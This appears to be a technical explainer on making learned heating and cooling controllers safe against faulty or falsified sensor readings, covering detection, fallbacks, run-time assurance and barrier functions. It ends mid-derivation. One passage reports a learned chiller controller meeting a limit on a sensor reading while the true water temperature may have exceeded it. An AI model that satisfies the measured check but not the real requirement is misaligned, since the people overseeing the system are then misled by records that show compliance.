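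The score of 0.77 came from a detector that found 95% of the false messages, but about a third of its alarms were wrong. The researchers had tuned all five detectors on this same attack, so this detector would probably score lower on a new one. The test data also contained a large share of attack traffic. In a real building, where attacks are rare, a larger share of the alarms would be false, for the same reason as in the example house.

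These detectors examine network messages rather than temperatures, so they complement the checks on the reading. A message that falsely reports 18 °C may look normal on the network but contradict the heat equation. An unexpected message that repeats the room's correct temperature would pass every temperature check but might look unusual on the network.

Some studies of attacks use data from ordinary faults. *Event-Triggered GAT-LSTM Framework for Attack Detection in Heating, Ventilation, and Air Conditioning* (2025) takes a public collection of equipment faults, including temperature sensors with an offset, and relabels them as attacks. This tests whether a detector recognises the physical effects, but not whether it can catch someone who adapts the false data to avoid it, because a faulty sensor's errors don't change in response to alarms.

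*Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) assumes a more capable attacker, who can falsify readings from several sensors at once so that simple comparisons with predicted values raise no alarm. The attacker cannot change the detector but can alter the past readings that reach it. A second sensor then helps only if the attacker cannot reach it too. For the example house, this is a reason to take the comparison value from a thermostat that doesn't share a network account or wireless connection with the controller's sensor.

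### A threshold with a known miss rate

Developers set all the thresholds described so far by judgement. Conformal prediction can instead set a threshold so that the detector misses at most a chosen share of faults. It needs examples of faults and a score that tends to be higher when the input is false.

Suppose the score is the disagreement between the reading and the physical prediction, and the developer has scores from 19 known faults. The developer may have to create these faults on purpose, because a single house produces few. If the next fault comes from the same source as the first 19, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The developer sets the threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores. The program then misses the new fault only if its score is the lowest of all 20, which has a probability of 1/20, or 5%.

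The argument holds however good or poor the score is. A poor score causes more false alarms but doesn't increase missed faults. If the 19 scores range from 0.6 to 15 °C, the threshold is 0.6 °C, and a working sensor's score rarely reaches it. But if one fault is a slow drift that scores 0.01 °C, the threshold falls to 0.01 °C and ordinary measurement noise sets off the alarm.

Sinha and colleagues applied the method to a simulated aircraft that estimates its position on a runway from camera images. Successive images in one journey resemble each other, so they cannot count as separate examples. The researchers therefore used one score from each journey, taken at the first moment when the position estimate was too far off. Their bound is

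probability of a miss ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + D

where δ is the miss rate that the developer enters, n is the number of faults in the calibration data, and D measures how much the faults in service differ from them. The middle term allows for rounding, because n examples offer only n + 1 places in the ranking. With δ = 5%, n = 19 and no difference between the two sets of faults, the bound is 10%.

Low miss rates require many examples of faults. To guarantee a total miss rate of 1% without raising an alarm at every step, the developer needs more than 99, but this is far fewer examples than retraining a neural network would take. In a photorealistic simulator of aircraft taxiing, Sinha and colleagues report a low rate of false alarms with orders of magnitude fewer examples than they had used to train the vision system. They did not test the method on a real aircraft.

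Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, counted an image as a fault only if it eventually leads an aircraft off the runway, because many perception errors have no serious consequence. They used a simulator to find such images at three times of day and in two kinds of cloud cover, then trained a detector on them and gave a conformal guarantee for the share it finds. A developer of the example house could likewise count only readings that would make the room at least two degrees too warm. A drift of 0.01 °C would then no longer force the threshold down, although the program would have to find the drift before it grew large enough to make the room that warm.

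The guarantee applies to faults on average, not to each kind of fault. If 19 of every 20 faults are sudden jumps and one is a slow drift, a detector that catches every jump but misses every drift still has a miss rate of only 5%.

The guarantee also weakens when conditions change, and D measures that change. D is the largest difference between any one event's probabilities under the two sets of faults, so it lies between 0 and 1. It increases if the developer calibrates with sudden faults and the sensors later drift, or if the family replaces the heater with one that the heat equation doesn't describe. With D = 20%, the bound in the example rises from 10% to 30%. Sinha and colleagues point out that calculating a tight limit for D requires further assumptions, so the developer may not know that the guarantee has weakened.

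An attacker who knows or guesses the threshold can choose false readings that score just below it, no matter how many faults the developer used for calibration. This can raise D to its maximum of 1. The bound then exceeds 100%, so the calibration provides no guarantee.

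## Choosing what to send instead

In fault A, clipping leaves the setpoint at 26 °C, five degrees above what the occupants need, because it uses no information except the command. A program that has also identified the 6 °C reading as false can choose a better setpoint. The table lists the possible fallbacks by how much of the learned controller's ordinary behaviour they preserve, from most to least.

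| Fallback | What it needs | How long it stays valid | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the reading and run the learned controller on the estimate | A second sensor, or a heat equation and the heater's running times | Hours with a heat equation, longer with a working second sensor | The estimate drifts, or the second sensor has the same fault |
| Use a simpler model that ignores the suspect input | A model trained in advance without that input | Weeks, while the house and the occupants' habits stay the same | It cannot respond to an unusual room temperature |
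| Repeat the last trusted command | One stored number | Until the controller would have changed it, often an hour or two | A temporary command lasts too long |
| Follow a fixed schedule | A clock and a few setpoints | Until habits or the season change | It ignores holidays, visitors and illness |
| Switch the heater off | Nothing | A few hours in winter | The room becomes too cold |

### Estimating the reading

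In fault A, the thermostat's own sensor still works, so its reading of about 21 °C can replace the false one. The learned controller then runs as usual and commands 21 °C, and the room stays at the temperature the occupants want. The same substitution also corrects fault C, which never triggers the ceiling. Because the two sensors are in different places, the program should allow for the usual difference between their readings, measured while both worked.

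Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that a faulty sensor's value can be predicted from fault-free sensors only if the building has redundant sensors. In a building with many sensors, the predictions that Chahine and Noura used to detect offsets could also replace the faulty readings. The example house has no second temperature reading to use in fault B.

The heat equation can fill that gap for a while. The program starts from the last trusted reading, adds the heat the heater has supplied and subtracts the heat the house has lost. At the next step it starts from its own previous estimate, so errors accumulate. If the developer has underestimated the heat loss by 10%, the estimate for a room at 21 °C rises above the true temperature by about 0.2 °C per hour. If the occupants can tolerate an error of 1 °C, the estimate expires after

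1 / 0.2 = 5 hours

This is slightly cautious, because the error grows more slowly as the estimate rises. The developer must set the expiry time in advance, because the error can't be measured during the fault without a second sensor. If the assumed heat loss were half the true value, which is possible given the uncertainty in the Indiana house, the error would grow by about 1 °C per hour and the estimate would expire after one hour.

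A missing reading can also be estimated from the building's daily routine. Ali and colleagues fill it in with a running average, which they keep for each sensor in each of the day's 288 five-minute slots. The latest reading counts for half of the average, the previous day's for a quarter, and so on. The program never updates the average with a filled-in value, so a long outage does not overwrite real measurements with guesses.

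This estimate does not drift from hour to hour, but it can be badly wrong after an unusual day. Suppose a family came home at noon yesterday to a house that had been at 6 °C for a week, and by 19:00 the room was at 21 °C. If the sensor stops sending at 19:00 today, the program fills the gap with the average of 21 and 6, which is 13.5 °C. If the controller's command falls linearly from 31 °C at a reading of 6 °C to 24 °C at 18 °C, the controller would request 26.6 °C, so a fallback can break the ceiling too.

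### The 2021 framework for faulty sensors

O'Neill and Zhu built the repair of readings into a learned controller for cooling. Their framework of 2021 uses three neural networks, trained separately and run in sequence:

1. A predictor estimates the current indoor temperature from 20 minutes of earlier indoor and outdoor temperatures and airflow commands.
2. A selector compares the new sensor reading with the prediction, in light of the recent history, and passes on the one it rates as more trustworthy.
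3. The controller combines the selected temperature with the time, the sunlight and a weather forecast, and chooses the airflow to each zone every 15 minutes.

The researchers created false readings to train the selector. In some examples, it chose between a true and a false temperature. In others, both were false, because the prediction may also be wrong in use, and the correct answer was the one closer to the true temperature. They also put false readings into the histories. In their preliminary experiments, the predictor worked better after training with a small share of false readings than with none or with many.

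A new building has few measurements to learn from, so the researchers first trained the predictor on temperature sequences from a simple heat model and then on measurements. The predictor then needed about a quarter as many measurements to reach the same accuracy. With eight days of fault-free data, its root-mean-square error was 0.045 °C, compared with 0.83 °C for the simple heat model alone.

Tests of the framework simulated a one-zone and a four-zone building, using August weather from Riverside, California. The comfort range was 19 to 24 °C. A false reading was a random temperature between 10 and 40 °C, and in most tests each one-minute reading had the same independent chance of being false. The table gives the rate at which the temperature left the comfort range, with the worst zone shown for the four-zone building.

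| Building and faults | Standard learned controller | With the framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One zone, no faults | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| One zone, 80% of readings false | 11.19% | 0.20% |
| Four zones, 40% of readings false | 30.6% | 2.63% |
| Four zones, 80% of readings false | 59.56% | 4.06% |
| Four zones, 10% chance each minute of a five-minute fault | 43.19% | 18.09% |

The framework helped in every test with faults, but much less when the faults lasted five minutes. These faults corrupt roughly 35 to 40% of readings, about as many as in the test with 40% independent faults, but the rate with the framework was about seven times as high as in that test, probably because the predictor's history then contains several false readings in a row. In fault A, the whole 20-minute history would soon consist of false readings. The tests included no fault that long, no constant offset or slow drift,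 and no heating season.

A developer could store the selected temperature in the history instead of the raw reading. During a long fault, the predictor would then work from its own earlier estimates and, like the heat equation, would need an expiry time.

In the four-zone building, the framework's energy cost was about 24% higher when 80% of readings were false than when none were, although O'Neill and Zhu describe it as cost-effective. The standard controller's energy cost fell as faults increased, but it let temperatures leave the comfort range far more often.

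### Later work on the same problem

Several of the same researchers later added a check on the controller's output in *Efficient and assured reinforcement learning-based building HVAC control with heterogeneous expert-guided training* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). A model predicts the room temperature at the next step and the worst case over the next few steps, and their program repeatedly adjusts the command to bring those predictions within the comfort range. The model starts from the measured state of the building, so a false reading of 6 °C would corrupt its predictions too. Readings therefore still need to be repaired when this check is used.

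*Study on Sensor Fault-Tolerant Control for Central Air-Conditioning Systems Using Bayesian Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses constant offsets, which the 2021 tests left out. Its program estimates the offset by searching for the correction that brings the faulty sensor's values into line with values inferred from the other sensors, then applies that correction to later readings. A filter excludes new data that do not fit the usual pattern, and the rest are added to the records for the next calibration.

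One study simulated a single-storey office in Chicago, introduced a sensor offset at noon and began correcting it at 12:30. For a room thermostat, the correction reduced the system's energy use by 2.98% and the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants by 0.67%. It worked better with low noise, seven days of earlier data and enough other measurements. The method can correct a sensor that always reads 3 °C too low, because its readings still follow the room temperature, but not one stuck at 6 °C.

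In *Sensor fault diagnosis and calibration based on voting mechanism for online application*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine calibration with forecasts from earlier readings and apply the method to a real system instead of a simulation.

### A model that does without the suspect input

*Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that judges whether a payment is fraudulent. The system depends on data from many banks, any of which may fail to answer. For each important group of inputs, the developers train another model without that group. When a bank's data are missing or corrupt, the system uses the model trained without them.

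The smaller model is more predictable because developers can measure its performance beforehand, and a fault in the excluded input cannot change it. They cannot easily predict how the main model will perform with a corrupted input.

If the main model is slow, the system may try it again within a time limit. With a limit of 300 milliseconds and 100 milliseconds per attempt, it can retry at most twice. It can also run a fallback model in parallel so an answer is ready when the time runs out. The last resort is a small model built into the main application, which still works when the service that runs the other models is down.

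Each step down this hierarchy can reduce accuracy. On a score that combines missed frauds and false alarms, the largest gap to the main model was about 9% for the ordinary fallback models and 58% for the built-in one. Less than 0.00001% of the volume went to the built-in model. These figures come from the payment company Trustly, where the researchers work.

With N groups of inputs, covering every combination in which some groups are missing and some remain requires 2^N − 2 models. That number grows quickly, from 6 for three groups to 14 for four. Polleti and colleagues give it as N!, which is also 6 for three groups but 24 for four. They advise keeping only a few models, and dropping a model if one with fewer inputs performs equally well.

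One such model would be enough for the example house. It would use the time and the outdoor temperature but not the room temperature, and it could learn that the occupants usually want 21 °C by day and 17 °C at night. It doesn't need the room temperature in faults A and C because the thermostat still measures it and turns the heater off when the room reaches the setpoint.

### Repeating a command, following a schedule or switching off

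Repeating the last trusted command works well in fault A, because that command was 21 °C. It works less well if the sensor fails on a cold morning, when the room is at 18 °C and the last command was 24 °C. The room reaches 21 °C after about 90 minutes, and a working controller would have lowered the setpoint by then. With the repeated command, the room keeps warming and reaches 24 °C after about 3.2 hours. An expiry time of 90 minutes prevents most of this extra warming.

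Saad Saoud tested this fallback, in which the controller keeps its previous action whenever a reading is missing, in the simulated building with carbon dioxide sensors. With 20% of readings missing at random, the controller's action differed from the reference controller's in 3.89% of steps, compared with 2.59% when under 1% were missing. Most of those gaps lasted only one 15-minute step, so the result gives little information about a sensor that fails for a whole evening.

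The example's enforcer already falls back on the last command, because the thermostat keeps its setpoint until a new one arrives. This fallback has no time limit. The declaration should add that after 90 minutes without a current command, the house follows a fixed schedule, such as 21 °C from 06:00 to 22:00 and 17 °C at night.

The schedule should run on the small computer in the house so that it keeps working if the internet fails. The schedule serves the same purpose as the neutral state in Google's cooling system, and Ali and colleagues also keep a rule-based program as a fallback.

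In fault B, an ordinary schedule fails because the thermostat always reads 6 °C, so any setpoint well above that keeps the heater on. A setpoint of 5 °C turns it off, so the system can still control the heater by time. Running it for six of the twelve steps in each hour averages 4 kW, which holds the room at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside. At −10 °C outside, the same schedule lets the room cool towards 10 °C, so the running time has to depend on the weather.

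Switching off seems the most cautious choice, and for many machines it is. In the example house, however, the room then cools according to

T(t) = 21 · exp(−t/10)

and falls below 16 °C after 2.7 hours and below 5 °C after about 14. With −10 °C outdoors, it would fall below 5 °C after about 7 hours and below freezing after about 11, with a risk of burst pipes. Switching off makes sense if the heater itself has become dangerous, or as a brief measure in fault B once the room is too warm. It is not a harmless default for a house in winter, and a system without one needs a separate argument that its fallback keeps the room safe.

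### Predictions that expire

*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022), from Microsoft, shows how to build expiry into a program. It is designed for small learned programs that manage the servers of a cloud service. Each program runs two independent loops. The model loop collects data, learns and makes predictions, and the actuator loop uses those predictions to change the server's settings.

The model loop discards data that fail a validity check. If too few valid data remain, or if the model's recent performance is poor, SOL sends a default prediction instead of the model's. The developer writes a cautious rule for this default, which may sacrifice efficiency to avoid harm. Every prediction has an expiry time, including the default, because it may depend on recent measurements. If the actuator loop has waited for its maximum time and has no unexpired prediction, it takes a safe action.

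One of the test programs decides when to run a processor above its normal speed. It makes a prediction every second and uses the normal speed, 1.5 GHz, as its default. If no valid prediction arrives within five seconds, it also returns the processor to that speed. Wang and colleagues injected faults into the program on a single server:

| Injected fault | Without the relevant safeguard | With it |
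| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of readings invalid | 17% lower performance | No loss of performance |
| A model that always chooses the highest speed, on work that gains nothing from it | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| A 30-second delay in the model as the processor becomes idle | 36% more power | 3% more power |

The delay results differ because SOL has two separate loops. Its actuator loop could act after five seconds, while a program that waited for its model kept the processor at high speed for 30 seconds. A house whose learned controller runs in the cloud needs the same separation, because only a program in the house can act when the connection fails.

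The safe default transfers less well to heating, because a processor can run at normal speed indefinitely but no single setpoint suits a house at all times. The expiry times also differ, because a processor's work can change within a second while a room takes hours to warm or cool by several degrees.

### Returning to normal

Restoring normal control should take more than one good reading. Suppose a loose connection gives each reading an independent 50% chance of passing the checks. If one good reading were enough, the system would keep switching between normal control and the fallback. If the system required 12 good readings in a row, which take one hour at five-minute intervals, this sensor would need an average of 8,190 readings, or about 28 days, to pass by luck. A working sensor that fails the checks once in 1,000 readings would pass on the first attempt about 99% of the time. The rule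 is less effective against a fault that disappears for several hours and then returns.

The checks must not rely on a substitute that has drifted. After five hours, the heat equation's estimate may be off by 1 °C, so a correct reading can differ from it. The thermostat's reading is better to compare against if its sensor works.

During the fallback, the learned controller can keep running without control of the heater. SOL similarly keeps updating a model that is performing poorly but withholds the model's predictions from the actuator loop. If the controller uses a history of readings, the program should fill the faulty period with estimates, marked as such, so that the controller doesn't resume with false readings in its history.

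Ali and colleagues use one threshold for giving control to a learned controller and another for taking it back. Unless an operator decides otherwise, the controller takes over only after at least five hours of trial operation with a predicted violation rate below 40%. The system takes control back when the measured rate reaches 60%. The gap prevents repeated switching when the rate stays near 50%. So far, their controller has run only in shadow mode, in which the system logs its commands without carrying them out.

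They also make the handover gradual by limiting how far a valve may move in one step from the last commanded position, whichever program set it. With a limit of 1 °C per step, the house would take 15 minutes to move from a fallback setpoint of 21 °C to a requested 24 °C. In this house, that makes little difference to the heat supplied, but if the sensor fails again during the handover, the setpoint will have moved only a degree or two. The limit must not delay a reduction that the ceiling requires.

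### The complete response procedure

The computer in the house can combine these parts in one procedure, which it runs every five minutes:

1. Check the reading. If it is missing, request it again after 10, 20 and 40 seconds.
2. If the reading is missing or suspect, substitute the thermostat's reading. If that is also suspect, use the heat equation's estimate for at most five hours.
3. Run the learned controller on the accepted or substituted reading.
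4. If no valid temperature is available, or the controller does not answer in time, use the simpler model. If that fails too, repeat the last trusted command for at most 90 minutes, then follow the fixed schedule. If the thermostat itself uses a bad sensor, control the heater by time.
5. Apply the ceiling to the resulting command, whichever program produced it.
6. Send the setpoint, and record the original reading, any substitute, the command before and after the ceiling check, and the program that produced it.
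7. Alert a person when a fallback begins or expires, or when the ceiling changes a command.
8. Return to normal only after 12 good readings in a row, and then raise the setpoint by at most 1 °C per step.

SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, a guide to engineering practice for machine learning, recommends retrying with growing pauses, as in step 1, up to a maximum number of attempts. Retrying can recover a lost message but cannot repair a stuck sensor. The guide also advises treating every violation as an incident and finding its cause, so the alert in step 7 should stay open until someone has found it.

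The reading has to be checked before the controller runs because a false reading can lead to a permitted command, as in fault C. A controller that learns or keeps a history may also store the false value before anyone notices a strange command.

The program has to apply the ceiling after every fallback because any fallback can contain an error. The estimate of 13.5 °C led to a command of 26.6 °C, and somebody might enter 30 °C in the schedule when they meant 20. If the program checked only the learned controller's commands, both setpoints would reach the thermostat.

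Using the mildest fallback first limits the harm from false alarms. About half the alarms from one of the detection checks described earlier were false. If the program substitutes the thermostat's reading after a false alarm, the occupants will hardly notice, but if it turns the heater off until somebody answers, the room can fall below 16 °C in less than three hours.

The procedure also works when a surprising reading is correct. When the family returns to a house at 6 °C, the range check rejects the reading, but the thermostat's sensor confirms it. The controller then uses the true temperature, and the heater warms the house at full power.

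### When an added part fails

Every added part can fail or make a sound system worse. Saad Saoud's median filter made the controller differ from the reference more often, and adding checks and a fallback to the filter did not undo this. The 2021 framework also slightly raised the rate outside the comfort range in the one-zone building without faults, from 0.08% to 0.15%.

If a part stops responding, a time limit can move the system to the next fallback. A wrong value is harder to handle. If the estimate is 10 °C for a room at 21 °C, the controller commands too much heat, but the ceiling still holds the setpoint at 26 °C, the same as with clipping alone. If the estimate is stuck at 30 °C, the controller may command almost no heat, and the ceiling does nothing to prevent a cold room.

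A setpoint floor of 18 °C would limit that harm, but it would also forbid the 5 °C setpoint that turns the heater off in fault B. The developer could allow setpoints below the floor only for the program that controls the heater by time, and only while the thermostat's sensor is suspect.

Parts that add little are better left out. For the example house, the thermostat's reading, a fixed schedule and the ceiling handle faults A and C without another neural network. The heat equation is worth adding for fault B if the house's records show its estimates stay accurate for several hours. A learned selector like the one in the 2021 framework makes more sense in a building with many zones and too many sensors for hand-written rules. Whatever the developer includes, the ceiling check should run as a separate program that does not use the estimates, so the ceiling stays in force if the estimating program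 crashes.

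## From a limit on the setpoint to a limit on the room temperature

In fault B, the thermostat reads the same faulty sensor as the learned controller. The enforcer clips the command of 31 °C to 26 °C, but the thermostat compares 26 °C with a constant sensor reading of 6 °C, so it never turns the heater off.

| Time since the fault began | Setpoint | Thermostat reads | Room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
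| 0 | 26 °C | 6 °C | 21 °C |
| 3.1 hours | 26 °C | 6 °C | 26 °C |
| 6.4 hours | 26 °C | 6 °C | 30 °C |
| 24 hours | 26 °C | 6 °C | 38 °C |

Every setpoint in the table is at or below the ceiling. A lower ceiling wouldn't help, because the thermostat would keep the heater on at a setpoint of 20 °C or even 10 °C.

A limit on the setpoint does not guarantee a limit on the room temperature. In the Indiana trial, a ban on setpoints below 17 °C ruled out one cause of a cold house, a low command from the learned controller. If the heat pump had broken down, the house would still have cooled, even with an acceptable setpoint. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* therefore overstates the ban's effect when it says the ban ensured the house never dropped to unsafe temperatures, whatever the learned controller's output.

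A setpoint of at most 26 °C keeps the room at or below 26 °C only if the thermostat's reading is correct, its switch opens, the heater stops warming the room once it is off, and nothing else heats the room. Fault B violates the first condition. Sunlight can violate the last, and controlling the heater cannot prevent that. A heating system can therefore guarantee only that the heater will not push the room above 26 °C.

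To enforce a limit on the room temperature, the system needs a trustworthy measurement of that temperature and a prediction of what the heater will do next. The alternative is a separate cut-out, a switch with its own sensor that disconnects the heater.

### Why switching off at the limit is too late

The example's heater gives off no heat once it is off, but many real heaters stay hot. Suppose a heavy brick stove with electric elements replaces it. The elements supply the same 8 kW, but they heat the bricks, and the bricks heat the room. Warming the stove by one degree takes 1 kWh, and the stove passes 0.2 kW to the room for every degree by which it is warmer than the room. With H the stove's temperature, T the room's temperature and q the power of the elements in kW, the equations are

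1 · dH/dt = q − 0.2 · (H − T)

2 · dT/dt = 0.2 · (H − T) − 0.2 · T

The stove has to be at 42 °C to hold the room at 21 °C. If the elements then run without a break, the room reaches 26 °C after about 8.1 hours. By then the stove is at 59.5 °C and passes 6.7 kW to the room, which loses only 5.2 kW. If the controller switches the elements off at this point, the room keeps warming for another 68 minutes and peaks at 26.4 °C. It stays above the 26 °C limit for about two and a half hours.

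*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on enforcers for physical equipment, distinguishes allowed states from safe ones. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. A state is safe only if some available command can keep the system within the limit from then on. In the house with the stove, a room at 25.9 °C with the stove at 59 °C is allowed but not safe. In the original house, every room temperature up to 26 °C is safe, because the room starts to cool as soon as the heater is off.

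### A bound on the heater's own temperature

Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues, in *Safe Temperature Regulation*, derive a rule that acts early enough because it limits the heater's temperature instead of waiting for the room temperature to reach its limit. Their model has two parts, a heater and the space it warms, so it fits the house with the stove.

The derivation starts from the moment when the room stops warming. At that moment the heat it receives equals the heat it loses:

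G_h · (H − T) = G_c · (T − T_s)

G_h is the heat flow from heater to room per degree of difference, G_c is the heat flow from room to outdoors per degree, and T_s is the outdoor temperature. Solving for T gives the temperature at which the room peaks:

T = (G_h · H + G_c · T_s) / (G_h + G_c)

In the house with the stove, both coefficients are 0.2 and the outdoor temperature is 0 °C, so the room's peak temperature is half the stove's temperature at that moment. Once the elements are off, the stove can only cool, so a room that is still warming cannot rise above half the stove's current temperature. A stove at 52 °C or less therefore cannot heat the room above 26 °C.

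The controller decides only once every five minutes, and the stove may warm in between. With P the heater's power, C_h its heat capacity and τ the time between decisions, it warms by at most P · τ / C_h, which is 8 × (1/12) / 1 = 0.67 °C. Subtracting this gives the heating bound:

B = [T_max · (G_h + G_c) − G_c · T_s] / G_h − P · τ / C_h

For a limit T_max of 26 °C, B is 52 − 0.67, or about 51.3 °C. The controller may heat for the next five minutes only if the stove is at or below that temperature.

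The bound overestimates how warm the room will get, because the stove cools while the room warms. When the stove was at 59.5 °C, the formula would have given a maximum room temperature of 29.8 °C, but the actual peak was 26.4 °C. This margin makes heating slower. In the same warm-up, the rule first switches off the elements after 3.2 hours, when the room is at only 22.3 °C, and the room then warms slowly to a little below 26 °C. Isasa and colleagues mention that tighter bounds are possible but would make the proof harder.

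The formula for B does not include the room's temperature, so a controller with a thermometer on the stove could apply this rule throughout fault B, unaffected by the false reading of 6 °C. If the outdoor temperature rises to 10 °C, however, the bound falls to 41.3 °C, and a controller that still used the old value could let the room reach 31 °C.

Isasa and colleagues aimed for a narrow band, so they also needed a lower limit. With both limits, neither switching the heater on nor switching it off is always a safe fallback. They derived a second bound, below which the heater must not stay off. For a floor of 18 °C in the house with the stove, this bound is 36.6 °C. Between 36.6 and 51.3 °C, the controller may switch the heater on or off.

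They checked the argument with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies mathematical proofs about systems combining software and physics. While working on the proof, they found that they had unknowingly assumed the heater is strong enough to start warming at once. In the house with the stove, this requires more than 6.8 kW, so 8 kW is enough. Under that assumption, the two bounds keep the temperature within its limits indefinitely, provided the equations describe the real system.

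### The incubator experiments

To test that proviso, Isasa and colleagues ran the controller on a small incubator, an insulated box with a heater and a fan. The air had to stay between 36.5 and 37.75 °C. (The paper's text gives the lower limit as 3.5 °C, but its figure shows 36.5 °C.) To make the test demanding, they had the controller heat and then cool the air, each for as long as the bounds allowed.

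The controller needs the heater's temperature, but the incubator did not measure it. A Kalman filter estimated it by combining a model's predictions with measurements. The filter used the same coefficients as the bounds.

| Coefficients | Heating bound | Air temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First fit to measurements | 49.5 °C | within the band |
| Second fit to the same system | 57.6 °C | within the band |
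| Second fit, heat capacity of the air nearly doubled | 58.0 °C | within the band |
| First fit, heat loss to the surroundings raised by 50% | 55.9 °C | outside the band |

The third result agrees with the theory, since the heat capacity of the air does not appear in either bound. A person could put objects in the box without invalidating the rule.

In the fourth result, the heating bound of 55.9 °C failed even though it lies between two bounds that worked, so its value alone cannot explain the failure. Isasa and colleagues attribute the failure to the Kalman filter, whose estimate of the heater's temperature was wrong because it relied on the same false coefficient. The first two fits both worked with bounds eight degrees apart, probably because each fit shifted the estimate along with the bound, whereas raising one coefficient by hand left the two mismatched.

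This is a common-cause failure because the same wrong number went into both the limit and the value that the controller compared with it. A thermometer on the heater would have kept the error out of the compared value.

The experiments show that a proved rule can hold a tight band on real equipment. They used only one device, with one run for each set of coefficients and about ten minutes of plotted data per run. They show that the controller can't tolerate a 50% error in the heat loss, but not how large an error it can tolerate.

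### Filtering commands by prediction

A large building's cooling plant is too complex to describe with two short equations. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that learns its predictions from the plant's records. DeepMind and Google developed the controller with Trane, a maker of building control systems, for plants that chill water for air conditioning. Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 commands.

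The program had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on measurements. It could guarantee the limits on commands, such as a chiller's maximum setpoint, because it never proposed anything beyond them. Limits on measurements, such as the resulting water temperature, held only if the model predicted the plant's response correctly. The heating controller's limits on setpoint and room temperature differ in the same way.

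At each step the program worked as follows:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of commands that obeyed all the limits on commands.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and the highest or lowest value of every limited measurement over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design but started their training from different random values.
3. It dropped every combination for which μ + α · σ > u. Here μ is the mean of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit, and α sets the degree of caution. Luo and colleagues used α = 1.
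4. From the rest it usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of steps it tried a promising but uncertain one in order to learn.

Suppose a house has a limit of 26 °C, and the networks predict a highest room temperature of 25.4 °C for one command and 25.8 °C for another, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. Adding one standard deviation gives 25.7 °C for the first command, which passes. It gives 26.1 °C for the second, so the program drops that command even though its mean prediction is within the limit.

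The allowance for uncertainty doesn't help against a false reading. In fault B, all ten networks would receive the reading of 6 °C and predict a cold room, so every command would pass.

A filter that predicts only 15 minutes ahead could also approve heating that breaks the limit later, because the room with the brick stove peaks 68 minutes after the elements go off. Luo and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in deciding how many chillers to run. A chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once in two hours, so the program would have had to predict two hours of demand before switching one off. They used rules written with the help of cooling engineers for that decision and the learned model for faster ones.

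If no combination passed the filter, control returned to the plant's older rule-based program. It also returned there when the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Someone then had to flip a switch to restore the learned controller.

The live trials lasted three months at each of two sites. The learned controller and the older program alternated daily, and the researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, leaving out the two hours after each changeover. The learned controller used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

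Its record on the limits is less clear-cut. It met the limits on measurements most of the time, about as often as the older program did. Both sometimes broke limits that people had set too tight, and some limits conflicted, so no command could satisfy them all. The team and Trane then relaxed those limits. These plants could accept a small amount of violation from the start, so the trials provide little evidence about a limit that must never be broken. The figures also come from the companies that built the system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

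A limit on a measurement restricts the sensor's reading, which can differ from the true temperature. In one case, the water had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C) according to a sensor in the main supply pipe. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, and the controller learned to set that chiller to 47 °F, which still gave a pipe reading of 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, which it is if the pipe sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was accurate instead, the water was 2 °F too warm even though every record showed compliance.

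### Shields, backup controllers and barrier functions

Engineers have three better-known designs for keeping a physical system within limits. They differ mainly in what they take for granted.

| Design | How it intervenes | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shield computed from a finite model | Blocks or replaces commands that could lead to a forbidden state | The model lists everything the surroundings can do |
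| Simplex, with a backup controller | Hands over to the backup before the system becomes unrecoverable | Somebody has verified the backup, and the switch happens in time |
| Control barrier function | Reduces a command as the system approaches the limit | The physical equation is correct, and a suitable function exists |

An engineer could compute a shield for the original house by dividing the room's temperature into states 0.1 °C wide and listing where each command could lead from each state within five minutes. A program marks every state above 26 °C as forbidden. It then marks any state from which every command might lead to a forbidden one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The finished shield allows only commands that cannot lead to a forbidden state. If the engineer assumes that the outdoor temperature stays at 0 °C, the shield is not guaranteed to keep the room at or below 26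 °C on a warmer day.

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of Simplex. An advanced controller, which may contain neural networks, normally runs the system. A simple baseline controller stands by, and a switching program hands it control just before the system would leave the recoverable region. This region is the set of states from which the baseline controller can still meet the requirement. In the house with the stove, Isasa's heating rule could serve as the baseline controller. The learned controller would then run the heating until the next five minutes of heating could take the system out of the recoverable region.

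Maderbacher and colleagues criticise much of the earlier work for assuming a verified baseline controller and a correct switch, which are the hard parts. They verify the baseline controller themselves. Such proofs tend to be overcautious, so the initial recoverable region is often too small and the baseline controller takes over more often than necessary. Their program analyses each such case while the system runs. If it can prove that the baseline controller would have kept the system safe, it adds those states to the region, and the advanced controller keeps control the next time they occur.

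The third design suits the original house well enough to work through by hand. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list barrier functions among the remedies that researchers have proposed for learned heating controllers, since training penalties alone give no hard guarantee at each step. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive within the limit and zero at the limit. For a temperature ceiling, the obvious choice is the distance to it:

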